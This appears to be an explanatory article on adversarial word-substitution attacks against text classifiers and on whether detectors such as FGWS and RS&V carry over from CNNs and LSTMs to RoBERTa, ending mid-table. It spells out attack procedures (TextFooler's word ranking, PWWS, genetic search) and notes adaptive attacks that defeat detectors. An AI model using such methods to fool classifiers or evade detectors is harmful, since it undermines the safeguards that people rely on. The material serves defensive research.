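# Why defences that work on small CNN and LSTM text classifiers may fail on large pretrained models such as RoBERTa

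## Text classifiers, word-substitution attacks and detectors

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. An attacker can often make one mislabel a review by changing a few words while keeping the meaning, and neural networks that label images have a similar weakness. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

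Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) give a typical case in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their classifier labelled a film review negative, with 78.0% confidence, when it complained about the film's terrible acting, plot and choice of actors. Their attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive, with 59.8% confidence.

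Some defences against word-substitution attacks retrain the classifier so that substitutions affect it less. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which labels each input as adversarial or clean. Researchers designed many of these defences for small convolutional and recurrent networks and later applied them to large pretrained models such as RoBERTa. Do the defences still work on these larger models, and if not, which of their assumptions no longer hold?

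### Three kinds of classifier

A word-level convolutional neural network (CNN) stores one static vector, a fixed list of a few hundred numbers, for each word in its vocabulary. It represents a text as a row of these vectors. Small filters slide along the row, and each computes a score for every window of, for example, three neighbouring words. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score over the whole text, and a final layer turns these scores into a probability for each label. A single high-scoring phrase can therefore determine the predicted label, wherever it appears in the text.

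The CNN design goes back to Yoon Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014), which put a single convolutional layer on top of pretrained word vectors. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked a version with word vectors of 200 numbers each and 100 filters for each of three window widths (3, 4 and 5 words). Its filters have 100 × 200 × (3 + 4 + 5) = 240,000 weights. The table of word vectors is far larger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 10 million numbers.

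A long short-term memory network (LSTM) starts from the same kind of table but processes the words in order, updating a running state at each word. The output layer then uses either the last state or the average of all the states. The LSTM that Alzantot and colleagues attacked had 128 units and averaged its outputs over all the steps. With 300 numbers per word, its recurrent layer has roughly 220,000 weights, about as many as the CNN's filters.

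RoBERTa is a transformer, and is much bigger than the small CNN and LSTM classifiers. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) presented it as a careful repeat of the pretraining of BERT, an earlier language model that they judged "significantly undertrained". In pretraining, the model learns to fill in masked words in a very large body of unlabelled text. It splits its input into subword tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using all the other tokens. The resulting vectors are contextual representations, so "poor" gets one vector in "poor service" and another in "poor families". To fine-tune the model as a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and trains the whole network a little further on labelled texts.

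Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared a CNN, an LSTM and RoBERTa in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. They used the base version of RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. It correctly labelled 93.4% of the test set of IMDb film reviews, against 86.0% for their CNN and 83.1% for their LSTM. The three models' input layers also handle unfamiliar words differently, and several defences depend on how the input layer handles them.

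### How a word-substitution attack proceeds

A word-substitution attack replaces some words with synonyms or near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The attacker usually has black-box access, meaning they can submit any text and get back a label with confidence scores, but cannot inspect the classifier's weights. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is a clear example.

It begins by ranking the words. For a text X with correct label Y, the attack deletes each word w in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in Y drops:

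importance(w) = confidence in Y for X − confidence in Y for X without w

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the attack adds the gain in confidence for the new label to that word's score. It then discards words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

Starting with the most important word, the attack collects up to 50 nearest neighbours using static word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together. It drops candidates with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate sentence-encoding model to discard those that change the meaning too much. The classifier labels every surviving version. If any versions flip the label, the attack returns whichever of those is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement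 that lowered confidence in Y the most and moves to the next word, until the label flips or the words run out.

After-attack accuracy is the victim classifier's accuracy once the attack has run on the inputs it classified correctly. On IMDb reviews, TextFooler reduced the CNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0%, the LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3%, and BERT's from 90.9% to 13.6%. Attacking BERT took more queries than attacking the CNN, about 1,134 per review compared with 524, and changed more of the words, 6.1% compared with 3.5%. Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words to choose which ones to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's after-attack accuracy on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

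Four attacks recur in the research on detection, and they differ mainly in how they choose words:

- PWWS: Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, take for each word the synonym from the WordNet dictionary that lowers confidence most, and order the replacements by that drop together with the word's influence on the prediction.
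- The genetic attack: Alzantot and colleagues pick words at random, favouring those with many near neighbours, and breed new versions of the text from the ones that come closest to flipping the label.
- TextFooler: Jin and colleagues rank words by deletion and replace them with neighbours in a table of static word vectors.
- BAE: Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, also rank by deletion, but mask the chosen word and take replacements from BERT's predictions for the gap.

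Pretrained classifiers resist word-substitution attacks better than small ones but are still vulnerable. In Mozes and colleagues' experiments on IMDb, PWWS left the CNN with 10.2% accuracy, the LSTM with 1.6% and RoBERTa with 41.0%; the genetic attack left them with 10.7%, 1.2% and 47.7%. Which attack does more damage also depends on the classifier. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE, when it only replaced words, did more damage than TextFooler to a CNN on IMDb (23% accuracy left, against 31%) but less to BERT (46% against 32%). They suggest, but did not test, that words predicted by BERT may not change BERT's own internal vectors much.

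Altered texts may not keep their meaning as well as the name "synonym" suggests. In the user study of Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of readers' responses matched the original sentiment. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that annotators identified the right sentiment for 79% to 83% of TextFooler's examples on three datasets, compared with 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. The annotators also rated the altered texts as less natural, and a detector can look for such awkward wording.

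*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes attacks on several pretrained models using a new genetic search guided by static word vectors.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a number for each input, such as the drop in the classifier's confidence after some change to the text, and flag the input if the number passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold so that the detector flags more inputs raises both rates.

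F1 combines them into one score. It is the harmonic mean of recall, which is the same thing as TPR, and precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial. If a test set holds equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, precision equals TPR/(TPR + FPR), and the harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

Mozes and colleagues balanced their test sets in this way, so their results provide a check on the formula. Their detector had a TPR of 76.4% and an FPR of 9.3% for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa with IMDb reviews. The formula gives an F1 of 1.528/1.857 = 0.823, which matches the 82.3% they report.

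A later benchmark, *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022), describes TPR in words that define precision. Its numbers fit the usual meaning of TPR, however, since the formula gives the reported F1 of 94.7% from a TPR of 98.9% and the fixed FPR of 10%. With the FPR fixed, F1 adds no information beyond TPR. It can also make a weak detector look better than it is. A detector that flags every input in a balanced set has a TPR and FPR of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. In a set with few adversarial examples, the same two rates would give a lower F1.

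AUC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean input, so random guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor TPR at the low FPR that a working system would need.

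All these scores depend on what the attacker knows. In a static attack, the attacker fools the classifier without knowing about the detector, which processes the finished examples afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to defeat both. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, ran both kinds against a CNN that sorts news items by topic. Under a static PWWS attack, the detector of Mozes and colleagues, which swaps rare words for more common synonyms, raised accuracy from 37.1% to 75.8%. Under an adaptive attack, accuracy with the detector was only 45.4%. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the adaptive test on RoBERTa, and most published comparisons between small and large classifiers use static attacks.

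### What it means for a defence to transfer

The claim that a defence "transfers" from a CNN to RoBERTa can mean three different things.

A defence can transfer to a new classifier in the sense that the same method works after re-tuning. For each classifier and dataset, Mozes and colleagues separately chose the frequency below which a word counts as rare. Their results show that the method transfers when it can be re-tuned on new validation data from the new victim model.

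Direct transfer is more demanding, since it requires a detector trained on the behaviour of one victim model, such as a CNN, to work unchanged on another. Good results after re-tuning do not show that it can, because changing a word may affect RoBERTa's confidence scores quite differently from the CNN's.

A defence can also fail because it relies on an assumption that does not hold for every architecture, and tuning cannot fix this. One baseline used by Mozes and colleagues replaces every out-of-vocabulary word with a related word from the classifier's vocabulary. RoBERTa can represent any string with subword tokens, so it has no out-of-vocabulary words to replace, and Mozes and colleagues ran the baseline only on the CNN and LSTM.

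Research on attacks uses "transfer" differently, to mean that an adversarial example made for one classifier also fools another. Jin and colleagues found moderate transfer of this kind, with BERT still correctly labelling 87.9% of the IMDb examples made for their LSTM. This result is not direct evidence about defences.

Wang and colleagues report the broadest side-by-side results for detectors from this period, testing three on a CNN, BERT and RoBERTa under static attack. DISP uses two BERT-based models to find and restore replaced words. FGWS is the rare-word method of Mozes and colleagues. RS&V, Wang and colleagues' own method, replaces words at random many times and compares the majority prediction with the original one. The table gives the average F1, in per cent, over five attacks.

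| Dataset | Detector | CNN | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (news topics) | DISP | 84.2 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| | FGWS | 84.4 | 87.1 | 83.1 |
| | RS&V | 93.2 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | DISP | 69.2 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| | FGWS | 86.3 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| | RS&V | 94.5 | 96.5 | 96.3 |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics) | DISP | 68.9 | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| | FGWS | 78.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 |
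| | RS&V | 92.8 | 93.0 | 89.8 |

Between the CNN and RoBERTa, five of the nine scores fall and four rise. The largest fall is 8.5 points, for DISP on news topics, and the largest rise is 9.1, for FGWS on Yahoo! Answers. On film reviews, all three detectors do better with RoBERTa as the victim. A general failure on pretrained models would not produce this mixed pattern, but the figures are compatible with failures tied to a particular detector, dataset or attack. Each classifier faced its own set of adversarial examples, so small differences mean little.

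Yoo and colleagues later released attack data for a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, but their benchmark cannot settle the question because its main detection results cover only BERT and RoBERTa.

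## How the input layers of CNNs, LSTMs and RoBERTa differ

A classifier's input layer turns text into the vectors that all later layers build on. Word-level CNNs and LSTMs look up a vector for each whole word, while RoBERTa looks up one for each subword token, so the same word changes affect their inputs differently.

An example from Mozes and colleagues helps explain the difference. The text, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", comes from SST-2, a collection of short passages from film reviews. Their RoBERTa classifier labelled it positive with 99.9% confidence. A PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the label to negative with 56.3% confidence. Each replacement is a synonym in some sense of the original word, since a smart answer can be cheeky and a sweet smell is an odour, but neither sense fits a film.

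### The word-level input layer

A word-level classifier splits the sentence at its spaces and looks up a static vector for each of the seven words. Mozes and colleagues started their CNN and LSTM from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. In GloVe, "orange" has one vector for both the fruit and the colour, as Pal and Tople note in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020).

The model's vocabulary usually consists of the words in its training data or the most frequent of them. Any other word is out-of-vocabulary, and all such words share one "unknown" vector. If neither "impertinent" nor "odoriferous" occurs in the training data, the classifier receives the vector for "a", the unknown vector twice, and the vectors for "and playful romantic comedy" after the attack. Any other pair of out-of-vocabulary words would produce the same input, so a rare synonym has the same effect as a misspelling or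 a random string of letters.

In a CNN, the effect of the change stays local at first. The CNN of Mozes and colleagues has 100 filters for each window width of two, three and four words. Without padding, the sentence has six two-word windows, five three-word windows and four four-word windows. Nine of the 15 windows include "smart" or "sweet", so the attack changes their scores. The other six, such as "playful romantic comedy", keep the same scores. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score, so a filter whose highest score came from "romantic comedy" gives the same output after the attack, unless an altered window now scores higher.

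The change spreads further in an LSTM. The state after "a" stays the same, but every state from the second word onwards depends on the new vectors. A changed word can't affect the states before it unless the developer adds a second LSTM that processes the words in reverse.

### Byte-pair encoding

RoBERTa's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses byte-pair encoding. This method builds a list of tokens by starting with single characters, counting every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large text, and merging the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It then repeats the counting and merging.

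An invented example shows the steps. Suppose the whole text consists of "sweet" six times, "see" three times, "feet" twice and "swim" once.

1. The pair "e" + "e" occurs 11 times, more than any other, so "ee" joins the list.
2. The pair "ee" + "t" now occurs 8 times, so "eet" joins the list.
3. The pair "s" + "w" occurs 7 times, so "sw" joins the list.
4. The pair "sw" + "eet" occurs 6 times, so "sweet" joins the list.

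To tokenise new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. "Sweet" becomes a single token, while "tweet", which was not in the text used to learn the merges, becomes three tokens, "t", "w" and "eet". The program needs only the list of tokens and the ordered list of merges, which are the two main arguments of Keras' *RobertaTokenizer*, a widely used implementation.

RoBERTa's list has about 50,000 tokens, according to *RoBERTa base model*, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its starting symbols are bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte has only 256 possible values, so 256 starting symbols are enough to build any string in any script. Programmers explain this choice in a comment in tokeniser code at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They estimate that starting from characters instead would require about 5,000 symbols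 for decent coverage of a text of 10 billion tokens, a large part of a typical list of 32,000.

RoBERTa's tokeniser uses a list of merges that favours frequent sequences, so common words tend to have a token of their own and rare words tend to split. The number of tokens in "odoriferous" or "impertinent" depends on the merges in that list. Whatever the number, the two replacements reach the model as different sequences of tokens, and neither becomes "unknown".

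### Positions, normalisation and attention

RoBERTa looks up a vector for each token in a table, much as a word-level classifier does for each word. In the base version, each vector has 768 numbers, so the table holds about 50,000 × 768 = 38.4 million numbers, or 31% of the model's 125 million parameters. These vectors are still static, so the token for "sweet" has the same vector in every sentence.

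The model then adds a second vector, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. LiBai, a software toolkit for training large models, lists 512 places for the base version. Layer normalisation follows. At each position, it subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If E is the token table, P is the position table and tᵢ is the token at position i, the result is

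xᵢ = LayerNorm(E[tᵢ] + P[i])

Each vector so far depends on one token and its position. Attention is the first step that mixes tokens. For every pair of positions i and j, the model computes a weight aᵢⱼ by comparing learned transformations of xᵢ and xⱼ. It then forms a weighted sum over all positions, where V is a learned matrix:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · V xⱼ

The weights for each position i are positive and sum to 1. If an attack changes x₃, the term aᵢ₃ · V x₃ changes for every i, and the other weights change too because the total must remain 1. The vector for "comedy" therefore differs from its original value after the first of the base model's 12 layers, whereas the CNN's score for "playful romantic comedy" stays the same. The change reaches every position, but it may be small at all of them.

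RoBERTa's output layer predicts the label from the vector at a start marker, which the tokeniser puts before the text. An attack on words doesn't change the marker itself, so the altered words can affect the label only through attention, which mixes information from the words into the marker's vector.

| | Word-level CNN or LSTM | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | Word | Whole word, word piece or single byte |
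| Size of the list | Varies with the training data, often tens of thousands | About 50,000 |
| Numbers per vector | Often 100 to 300 | 768 |
| Unlisted word | One shared "unknown" vector | A sequence of listed pieces |
| Word order | Windows in a CNN, processing order in an LSTM | Position vectors, up to 512 places |
| Reach of a changed word after the first layer | Nearby windows in a CNN, later states in a one-way LSTM | Every position |

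### Rare synonyms and the unknown vector

An experiment in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* shows the effect of the unknown vector on a single news item about the computer company HP. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) replaced the item's first word, "Storage", with eight synonyms, one at a time, and recorded how far the log-likelihood of the correct label fell in 21 classifiers.

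Within each of the 12 word-level classifiers, five of the synonyms ("entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing") lowered the log-likelihood of the correct label by exactly the same amount. In one classifier this was 4.14, which means that the probability of the correct label shrank by a factor of about 63. The other three synonyms, "store", "depot" and "memory", lowered the log-likelihood in that classifier by 4.16, 6.38 and 1.25. The most likely explanation is that the five words were missing from the vocabulary and shared one vector, although Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the identical values. In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), no synonym lowered the log-likelihood by more than 0.02.

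Rare words can still change RoBERTa's prediction, as the flipped label of the romantic comedy shows. The word frequencies in Mozes and colleagues' study suggest that attacks on RoBERTa use unseen words, meaning words absent from the training data, about as often as attacks on a CNN do. For each attack, they averaged the substitutes' log frequency in the training data, first over all substitutes and then over only those that occurred there. For PWWS on SST-2, the two averages were 2.8 and 3.8 against the CNN, and 2.9 and 4.0 against RoBERTa. If an absent word counted as 0 in the first average, a little over a quarter of the substitutes were absent for each model. An attack can therefore succeed with unseen words even when the classifier has no unknown vector.

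These frequencies come from the labelled reviews, however, and a word "unseen" there may have occurred many times in RoBERTa's pretraining text, which amounts to 160 GB according to Hugging Face. RoBERTa may then represent the word's general meaning reasonably well but have no labelled example that links it to a positive or negative review. This is a plausible explanation for why rare synonyms still work against RoBERTa, but neither study tests it.

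Yuan and colleagues give evidence that the labelled data cause part of the weakness in all these models, regardless of how their input layers handle rare words. They searched for word replacements that lowered an ensemble's confidence across many training examples. One rule turns "brilliant" into "brainy" in positive film reviews. Their association scores imply that "brilliant" was associated with positive training reviews, whereas "brainy" occurred only in negative ones. They then applied such rules to news items, changing up to 30% of the words without querying the victim classifiers. The rules fooled the LSTMs 75.9% of the time, the CNNs 75.1% and the BERT family 33.0%. On film reviews, they fooled the BERT family 58.3% of the time.

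### When a replacement changes the number of tokens

A word-level classifier receives seven vectors both before and after the attack on the romantic comedy example, but RoBERTa may receive a longer sequence after it. If "impertinent" and "odoriferous" take more tokens than "smart" and "sweet", every token in "and playful romantic comedy" moves to a later position and gets a different position vector. The input vectors for these unchanged words then differ even before the first attention layer.

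Long texts can also lose words at the end. Mozes and colleagues limited RoBERTa's input to 256 tokens for IMDb reviews, so each extra token near the start of a review that already reaches the limit pushes one off the end. A detector that compares RoBERTa's vectors position by position before and after a replacement would have to align the two sequences first, although a detector that compares only the final confidence scores would not.

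The clearest measurements of extra tokens come from a different task, telling AI-written text from human writing. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack that replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". On a matched sample, the attack multiplied the number of tokens by 3.40 in BERT, 4.00 in RoBERTa and 4.12 in DeBERTa, a later transformer with a modified form of attention. None of the three tokenisers produced any unknown tokens. RoBERTa's produced none because it works on bytes, but BERT's does have an unknown token, so its result may not hold for other characters.

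Broken-up words can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy if its training data did not include them. Mady and colleagues trained one version of DeBERTa on text in which they had replaced all look-alike characters with ordinary letters. At a false positive rate of 1%, it recognised 95.3% of unaltered AI-written texts but only 11.0% of those with look-alikes. With the same training text, but with look-alikes also replaced in the test texts before tokenising, DeBERTa recognised 95.4% of the attacked texts.

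They conclude that the vulnerability is a property of subword tokenisation. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they did not test a word-level classifier. Such a classifier would probably map most of the altered words to its unknown-word vector and might do just as badly. They also measured the extra tokens in RoBERTa but not the resulting damage, because in their benchmark tests they restored the ordinary letters before passing the text to the model.

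These results don't carry over directly to synonyms either. Mady and colleagues' best model recognised 96.8% of AI-written texts with synonym replacements, almost the same as the 97.0% for unaltered texts. The benchmark's creators chose the synonyms in advance without querying the model, so the test was much easier than a PWWS attack. Still, the result suggests that synonym replacement alone does not cause a collapse like the one with look-alikes, even though some synonyms may split into several tokens.

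### Which differences affect whether an attack transfers

Yuan and colleagues also ran the broadest test of how a classifier's design affects its response to adversarial examples made for another classifier. They trained or fine-tuned 63 models on news topics and film reviews. Sixty were CNNs, LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs of various depths, which took words, characters or both as input. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each model, they collected 500 successful adversarial examples and tested them on the others.

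Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, so a raw transfer rate would be misleading. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of each target model from a different random start and measured how often examples made for one copy fooled the other, which gave a base rate for that design. They then changed one feature of the model used to make the examples and measured the gap between the new transfer rate and the base rate. A larger gap means that the feature matters more. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

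| Feature changed | News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | News, genetic attack | Film reviews, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Type of word vector | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, with tokenisation first, but the gaps under the genetic attack are small. The result is also weaker evidence about RoBERTa than it seems, because no two models in the study differed only in using subwords instead of words. Only the three BERT-family models used subword tokens, and they were also the only transformers and the only models with fully pretrained layers. The large gap for tokenisation must therefore come mainly from comparisons between words and characters.

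The transfer rates for news items under PWWS support the same conclusion, with the same limitation. Examples made for CNNs fooled the BERT family 16.9% of the time, while examples made for the BERT family fooled CNNs 34.8% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pretraining and subwords make the BERT family more robust. They also observe that its predictions depend on more of the words in a text, whereas the other models often rely on a few keywords. They illustrate this with one example, the HP news item, which doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

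Character-level models also lack an unknown-word vector. Examples made for the BERT family fooled them 32.8% of the time, compared with about 22% for examples made for word-level models. This may be because attacks on word-level models often exploit the unknown-word vector, which would not help against a model that processes spelling. Leaving out examples with out-of-vocabulary words would test this explanation, but Yuan and colleagues do not report doing so.

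In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) later made the stronger claim that an attack works well only when the classifier it was made for and the classifier it is used on have word vectors of the same width. They trained LSTM-based classifiers with ten vector widths, from 100 to 1,100 numbers per word, attacked each with a method based on TextFooler, and tested the resulting examples on all ten. On IMDb reviews, a classifier's accuracy was 22% to 33% on examples made for it and 68% to 86% on examples made for the others. On tweets, the ranges were 56.4% to 67.0% and 65.0% to 74.8%.

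Their experiment does not separate the effect of width from the effect of retraining, because the tests with matching widths used the same network the examples had been tuned to, while those with different widths used a separately trained one. The comparison tables include no second network of the same width trained from a different random start, the control that Yuan and colleagues used for their base rate. If width were the cause, networks of similar width should also behave alike. But examples made for the IMDb model of width 1,050 left the models of width 1,000 and width 100 with the same 79% accuracy, a pattern that separate training alone could produce.

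Chattopadhyay and colleagues used their finding to build a defence that takes a majority vote among three or five classifiers of different widths. With three members, accuracy on the transferred IMDb examples ranged from 64% to 86%. The method may still be useful if separate training is the real cause, but it would take far more computation with RoBERTa. Word vectors of a new width are quick to train, whereas a RoBERTa of a new width needs new pretraining. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but their tables give only its accuracy on unaltered text. An attacker could also target the vote directly, and Yuan and colleagues found that examples made against an ensemble transfer better than those made against a single model.

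### From input differences to detector failure

Differences in the input layer might explain why a detector scores poorly on RoBERTa. Suppose that a detector replaces "odoriferous" with a common synonym and looks for a jump in the classifier's confidence. In a CNN, the replacement may swap the vector for unknown words for an informative one. RoBERTa already represents the original word with informative pieces, and the surrounding words contribute to the prediction through attention. The jump could then be smaller and the attack harder to detect.

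This explanation is plausible, but the detection results do not consistently support it. If it held generally, Mozes and colleagues' rare-word detector should do worse on RoBERTa than on a CNN, but it does better on film reviews. The explanation applies most directly to their out-of-vocabulary baseline, which has no words to replace when the model is RoBERTa. For other detectors, the effect of the input layer is still a hypothesis.

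A direct test of tokenisation would train two classifiers with the same architecture, data and pretraining, one on words and the other on subword tokens, and run the same detector on attacks against both. None of the studies of input layers described here ran this experiment. A CNN and RoBERTa differ in tokenisation, depth, size and pretraining, so if the detection score drops from one to the other, any of these differences could have caused it.

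## Detectors that replace or remove words and compare predictions

Some detectors edit the input by replacing words with synonyms or removing words, then run the victim classifier again and compare the two predictions. They need only the classifier's predictions, not its weights, so the same procedure runs on a CNN, an LSTM or RoBERTa. How well it works on each depends on how the edits change that classifier's predictions.

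### Replacing rare words with common ones

Word-substitution attacks tend to insert words that are rarer than the ones they take out. FGWS, short for frequency-guided word substitutions, exploits this by reversing the direction of the swap. In the notation of Mozes and colleagues, φ(w) is the natural logarithm of the number of times the word w occurs in the classifier's training data, and f(X)_y is the classifier's confidence in label y for the text X. The algorithm has four steps:

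1. Record the predicted label y, and collect every word in X for which φ(w) is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these rare words, list its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors (K is 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2).
3. Take the most frequent word on the list and swap it in, provided it is more frequent than the word it replaces. The edited text is X′.
4. Flag X as adversarial if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where γ is a second threshold.

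In the attacked romantic comedy example, FGWS replaces "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which happens to restore the original text. RoBERTa's confidence in the negative label falls from 56.3% to 0.1%. The score is 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562, so FGWS flags the text for any γ below 0.562.

Both thresholds need tuning. Mozes and colleagues tried eleven values of δ for each classifier and dataset, and kept the one that best detected a simple attack on validation data. They then set γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of clean validation texts. A stricter limit lets many more attacks through. At limits between 1% and 5%, FGWS caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial IMDb reviews made for RoBERTa and 31.7% to 67.2% of the SST-2 passages, depending on the attack and the limit.

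Two of their examples show how FGWS goes wrong. In the first, a clean passage compares a film to a Tony Hawk skating video set to "jersey shore techno". FGWS replaced the skateboarder's name with "kevin pitch" and the soundtrack with "new sea music", and RoBERTa's label flipped from negative (83.6%) to positive (65.7%). The score, which is the drop in confidence in the original label, was 0.493, high enough to cause a false alarm. In the second, the genetic attack flipped a review's label by changing "old" to "ancient" in "the same old killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, evidently too often to count as rare. FGWS therefore changed nothing, so the score was zero and the attack was missed.

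### The frequency gap and the FGWS results for each classifier

Mozes and colleagues measured the frequency gap separately for each victim model, and the table gives their results for PWWS. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, and by convention 0.8 counts as a large effect. The last column leaves out substitutes that never occur in the training data.

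| Dataset | Victim | Mean φ, replaced words | Mean φ, substitutes | d | d, seen substitutes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| | LSTM | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | CNN | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| | LSTM | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A gap of 2.5 on this scale, as for RoBERTa on IMDb, means that a typical replaced word is about 12 times as common as a typical substitute. The gap is slightly narrower for RoBERTa than for the two small models. If the gap alone decided how well FGWS works, RoBERTa would be the hardest victim to protect and the LSTM the easiest. The F1 scores, in per cent, don't follow that order:

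| Dataset | Attack | CNN | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 83.9 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| | Genetic | 83.5 | 78.0 | 85.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 63.9 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
| | Genetic | 60.3 | 62.8 | 67.7 |

RoBERTa has the highest score in three of the four rows. Mozes and colleagues also ran two simpler attacks that choose words at random, and RoBERTa leads in seven of eight comparisons when those are included. The LSTM has the widest frequency gap on IMDb but the lowest scores there. FGWS uses rarity to choose which words to replace, but it can flag a text only if replacing them changes the prediction.

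Mozes and colleagues' baseline, NWS (naive word substitutions), replaces only words outside the CNN's or LSTM's vocabulary, which helps to separate the effect of a word's rarity from the effect of the unknown vector. On IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, its F1 was 45.4% for the CNN and 41.7% for the LSTM, far below FGWS. On SST-2 it came closer to FGWS, with 55.1% for the CNN and 55.9% for the LSTM.

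The word frequencies suggest why. About a quarter of the substitutes on SST-2 were unseen, but by the same calculation only about 11% were unseen in PWWS attacks on the CNN with IMDb reviews, so NWS had few words to replace in the IMDb reviews. When the attack picked both words and synonyms at random, nearly half of the substitutes on SST-2 were unseen, and NWS beat FGWS (71.4% against 69.2% for the CNN).

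These figures also make it less likely that FGWS works on a CNN mainly by replacing words that share the unknown-word vector. On IMDb, roughly nine in ten of the substitutes used against the CNN had their own vectors, so FGWS mostly exchanged one known word for another, which it can do equally well with RoBERTa.

### Replacing words at random and taking a vote

RS&V (randomized substitution and vote) chooses words to replace at random rather than by rarity, though it leaves the most frequent words unchanged. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an attack finds a combination of words that together mislead the classifier, so random changes will probably break up the combination. The detector makes 25 copies of the text and replaces randomly selected words in each with random synonyms. The number of words selected equals 60% of the text's length for news items and question topics, and 80% for film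 reviews. RS&V then adds up the classifier's logits (the raw scores for each label before conversion to probabilities) over all 25 copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the label of the unedited text, RS&V flags the text.

Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on a CNN that sorts news items. When they replaced 40% of the words with an "unknown" marker, the CNN still labelled over 90% of clean items correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the items altered by TextFooler. Synonyms worked better than the marker because they preserved more of the meaning. Wang and colleagues chose the settings on the same CNN. Its accuracy levelled off at around ten copies, and they then used 25 copies for every classifier.

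The average RS&V scores given earlier differ by at most 3.0 points between the CNN and RoBERTa on any dataset, which suggests that settings found on the CNN did not suit RoBERTa badly.

The results differ between attacks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the change in F1, in percentage points, when the victim is RoBERTa instead of the CNN. The PSO attack searches for substitute words with a swarm of candidate texts, and the HLA attack uses only the predicted label, not confidence scores.

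| Detector | Dataset | Genetic | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS&V | AG's News | −1.3 | −5.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| | IMDb | +1.9 | −0.1 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| | Yahoo! Answers | −2.3 | −6.1 | −1.1 | −6.4 | +0.9 |
| FGWS | AG's News | −0.3 | −8.8 | +2.6 | −3.1 | +3.1 |
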